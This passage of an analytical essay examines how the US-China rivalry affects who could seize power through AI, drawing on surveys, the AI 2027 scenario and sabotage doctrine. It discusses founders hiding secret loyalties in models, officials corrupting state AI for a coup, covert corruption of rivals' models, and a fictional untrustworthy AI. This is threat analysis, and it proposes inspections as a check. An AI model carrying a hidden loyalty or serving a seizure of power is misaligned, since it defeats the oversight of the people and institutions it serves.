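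China's manufacturing and its policy of rapid adoption could instead bring Stage 3 forward. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. China also generates more than twice as much electricity. Its "AI+" initiative promotes AI use throughout the economy, and Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve AGI.

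CSIS nevertheless doubts that China has a clear advantage in adoption, because the surveys conflict:

| Survey | China | United States or North America |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Use of AI overall (McKinsey, 2025) | 56% | 57% |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |

None of these surveys measures AI use by police, courts and armies, which matters most for Stage 3. The Party can order a police bureau to adopt a system whether or not local companies find AI useful, although the bureau may then use it badly.

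Factory robots are also weak evidence about robot police. A welding robot repeats a task in a place built for it, whereas a police robot would have to cope with stairs, crowds and people trying to disable it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots succeeded in only 12% of real household tasks. AI agents did much better at ordinary computer work, completing about 66% of the tasks in one test, within six percentage points of human performance.

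Stage 3 might therefore arrive in two parts. AI could take over much of the work of censors, clerks and prosecutors years before it could replace the officers who make arrests. China may well automate the desk work first, since its courts and police already use AI for some of it. The leadership would then know much more about its officials and citizens but would still depend on people to use force.

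| Chinese actor | What the actor would need | Likely effect of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Automated research inside the company | A long delay |
| Security chief or administrator | Automated police or guards during a succession | Some delay, depending mainly on robotics |
| Party leadership | Automated monitoring and paperwork, then automated force | Little delay to the first, more to the second |

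If much of the state is automated before Chinese developers reach Stage 2, founders will face well-informed police by the time they can hide a loyalty in a model. They might still have an opportunity when the state replaces its older systems. If the police upgraded every year, a founder would have a new chance each year to install a disloyal model, so inspectors would have to check every upgrade as carefully as the first purchase.

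### How each government alarms the other

According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger of soft nationalization is that each country takes the other's measures as evidence of militarization. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic and the presence of the company's engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security. American analysts often describe Chinese developers as nationalized in all but name.

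Both can cite real evidence. A former director of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board, and American executives have compared their products to nuclear weapons. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Chinese military has sought models from private developers, and officials can compel those developers to cooperate.

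The cycle could begin when Washington learns of a dangerous model and demands early access to the next one. Beijing might conclude that American developers are working for the military, and respond by placing more officials inside Chinese companies and restricting what those companies share abroad. American analysts would then treat the restrictions as proof that the companies belong to the Chinese state, and Washington would tighten its control over American developers again. This could happen even if neither government wanted a confrontation.

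The events of 2026 fit this pattern, but mutual alarm may not have caused them. Washington restricted Fable 5 after a warning about its safeguards, and Beijing had commercial as well as military reasons to discuss limits on overseas access to Chinese models. Rivalry probably made both governments more willing to act, but each might have done much the same without it.

The rivalry's effect on timing may reverse as alarm grows. At first, fear of losing the race makes the US government reluctant to slow its companies, which lengthens the control gap and helps company leaders. After a serious shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or the theft of a model, the same fear would justify an emergency takeover, which would close the gap and help the president. In China, an American advance could lead the Party to take direct control of developers before any founder reached Stage 2.

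Rivalry could also bring Stage 3 forward in both countries. If either army deployed autonomous weapons widely, the other would find it hard to wait for its legislature or engineers to settle whom the weapons should obey.

Talks might slow the cycle. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested a global body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could include China. According to the Cairo Review's essay, the two governments' planned dialogue is likely to produce, at best, narrow understandings on incidents, catastrophic risks and attacks by non-state groups. Even these would help if they gave officials a way to ask about an alarming development before reacting to it.

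### Whether the two systems are converging

The Cairo Review describes the United States as moving from a market-led system towards strategic oversight, and China as moving from oversight towards more selective steering. In both countries, developers would remain private, but the state would influence what they could release, whom they could sell to and how they served the armed forces.

The American and Chinese governments are converging in the tools they use, though from different starting points. Both use procurement, export controls and early contact with developers, and both hold shares in technology companies. But Segal writes that the Chinese Communist Party is "in command", whereas the United States has not settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. He regards the stability of China's arrangement as a competitive advantage. The unsettled American relationship still has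 some value for preventing unchecked power, because companies that can refuse the president's demands limit the president's power.

Even if both countries ended up steering private developers with identical tools, some important differences would remain:

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer challenge an order? | Yes, in courts that sometimes rule against the government | Not before an independent court |
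| Who can dismiss the national leader? | Voters, or Congress through impeachment | Senior Party figures, if enough of them combine |
| Who can dismiss a developer's chief executive? | The board or controlling shareholders; officials would need a legal basis | The owners formally, but officials can force a change |
| Who can expose an abuse? | Legislators, journalists and litigants | Mainly inspectors who answer to the Party |

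Informal steering would weaken the American checks in this table. A company can ask a judge to overturn a written order, but it would struggle to sue over a phone call from an official or an expectation that it will share its models early. It may also stay silent because it wants the next contract. The more the government relies on voluntary arrangements, the fewer decisions courts can review. Elections would still matter, but voters can't hold a president accountable for pressure they never hear about.

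### AI 2027 compared with events

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows both countries month by month. In it, Chinese developers are short of chips and about six months behind their American rivals in mid-2026, when China's leader commits fully to AI and begins nationalizing research. The best Chinese researchers gradually join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and most new chips go to a secure site beside a nuclear power plant.

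In the scenario, Chinese spies steal a leading model in early 2027 from OpenBrain, a fictional American developer. The American president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese developer DeepCent, but they do little damage because its site is isolated from outside networks. The U.S. government also tightens security at OpenBrain. In October 2027, after a leak reveals that OpenBrain's newest AI may be untrustworthy, the White House creates an oversight committee of officials and company leaders.

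| *AI 2027* | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | About 10% of what the world has added since 2022 |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Four to nine months, for released models |
| China begins merging its developers in mid-2026 | Separate companies still compete, and officials steer them |
| One secure site receives most of China's new chips | Huawei and DeepSeek have separate projects in Inner Mongolia |
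| A joint committee oversees the leading US company from October 2027 | A federal task force has existed since October 2026, but it does not manage any company |

The scenario was accurate about China's technical position, but so far Beijing has not openly merged its AI developers as it did in the scenario. Beijing faced nearly the same conditions that led to the fictional merger, so a moderate lag and a shortage of chips were evidently not enough to cause one. This supports the steering view, though a secret merger is possible and a bigger American advance could still provoke an open one.

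China also has nothing like the scenario's giant central site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the country's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the largest American site's capacity.

The American comparison is harder to assess because the committee is not due until October 2027. Washington became involved earlier than in the scenario, but its role is weaker because officials negotiate with several companies from outside instead of sitting inside one company and sharing in its decisions. This arrangement leaves company leaders freer at Stage 2, but it also avoids the fictional committee's main weakness, that a handful of officials and executives end up jointly controlling the strongest AI.

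### What foreign-policy experts expect

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a CFR survey from April to June 2026 on how AI might change world order by 2035. Of the 362 respondents, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Few chose a position near the middle.

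More than 60% of respondents thought that a serious accident or the nationalization of a developer would concentrate the capability, and 53% thought that a conflict between the United States and China would do so. These answers support the idea that a crisis would leave fewer independent developers, and so fewer companies that could check one another's models.

Nearly 70% of respondents expected frontier developers to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actor. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that company leaders will keep their power, because the question left out governments. A respondent could have chosen developers and still thought presidents and Party leaders would gain far more.

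The survey also has serious limits:

- CFR recruited respondents from its own members and a network of partner institutes, so they do not represent experts in general.
- Of those who gave their location, 84% were based in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific.
- Only 237 people answered every section.
- Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49.

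The age imbalance is a smaller problem than the near-absence of Chinese respondents. If the three main age groups had counted equally, about 49% would have expected concentration. But the survey is about how two governments will behave, and almost all of its respondents came from one side. The survey also counts how many actors can build frontier AI, which is a poor measure of who controls them, because three developers that all obeyed one president would still count as three.

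### Whether rivals would sabotage a bid for power

A foreign government might stop an actor that nobody at home could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dictate to everyone else. Other states would therefore rather disable the project than wait to find out which happens. Because every state knows this, none should attempt such a project.

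Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a state could escalate attacks on a rival's AI development. It would begin with espionage and then covertly degrade the rival's training runs or corrupt its models. If that failed, it could openly hack data centres or their power plants, bomb them, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult because a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders could still sabotage it.

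The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a company that automates its research may look from outside as if it is only serving more customers. A rival might notice too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Bombing a data centre also does not destroy copies of a model held elsewhere.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on how much a rival would have to fear. James Fearon argues that AI will not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another, because no state could test a disarming first strike or be confident that it would work. If so, states have less reason to attack a rival's developers. Karl Mueller argues that leaders who wrongly think a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence may still strike first. He also notes that victims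 could struggle to identify the attacker after a covert strike, which makes such strikes harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

An American chief executive close to decisive capability could accept government protection against sabotage, but that would let officials into the company and shorten the control gap. Refusing it would leave the company to face a foreign intelligence service alone. The executive might instead hurry or hide the work, and could cite the danger of spies to justify limiting access to a few trusted people. The threat of sabotage could therefore lead to the exclusive access that makes a seizure of power possible.

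A president would benefit more clearly, because foreign sabotage, or a credible warning of it, could justify taking over a developer, classifying its work and telling Congress less. But a president who openly sought superintelligence to dominate other countries would also make an attack on the project more likely.

Foreign sabotage could also create new opportunities for a coup inside China. A foreign service that bribed an administrator to corrupt the state's AI would give that person the access needed for a coup. The administrator might use it for the foreign service, for a faction in the Party or for personal gain, and investigators would find it hard to tell which.

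Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that rivals inspect one another's large projects, perhaps using AI that could check a site without revealing its secrets. Such inspections might expose a company leader's hidden project as well as a government's, if the inspectors checked both who controlled the models and what the models could do.

The threat would do least to stop a leader who sought unchecked power only at home. A Party leadership that automated censorship and policing with models a year behind the frontier would not threaten America's survival, so Washington would have little reason to risk a war over it. Washington also could not easily disable systems that ran on ordinary chips in hundreds of cities. Beijing would likewise have little reason to risk a war over an American president who used AI to weaken courts and elections but did not try to dominate China.
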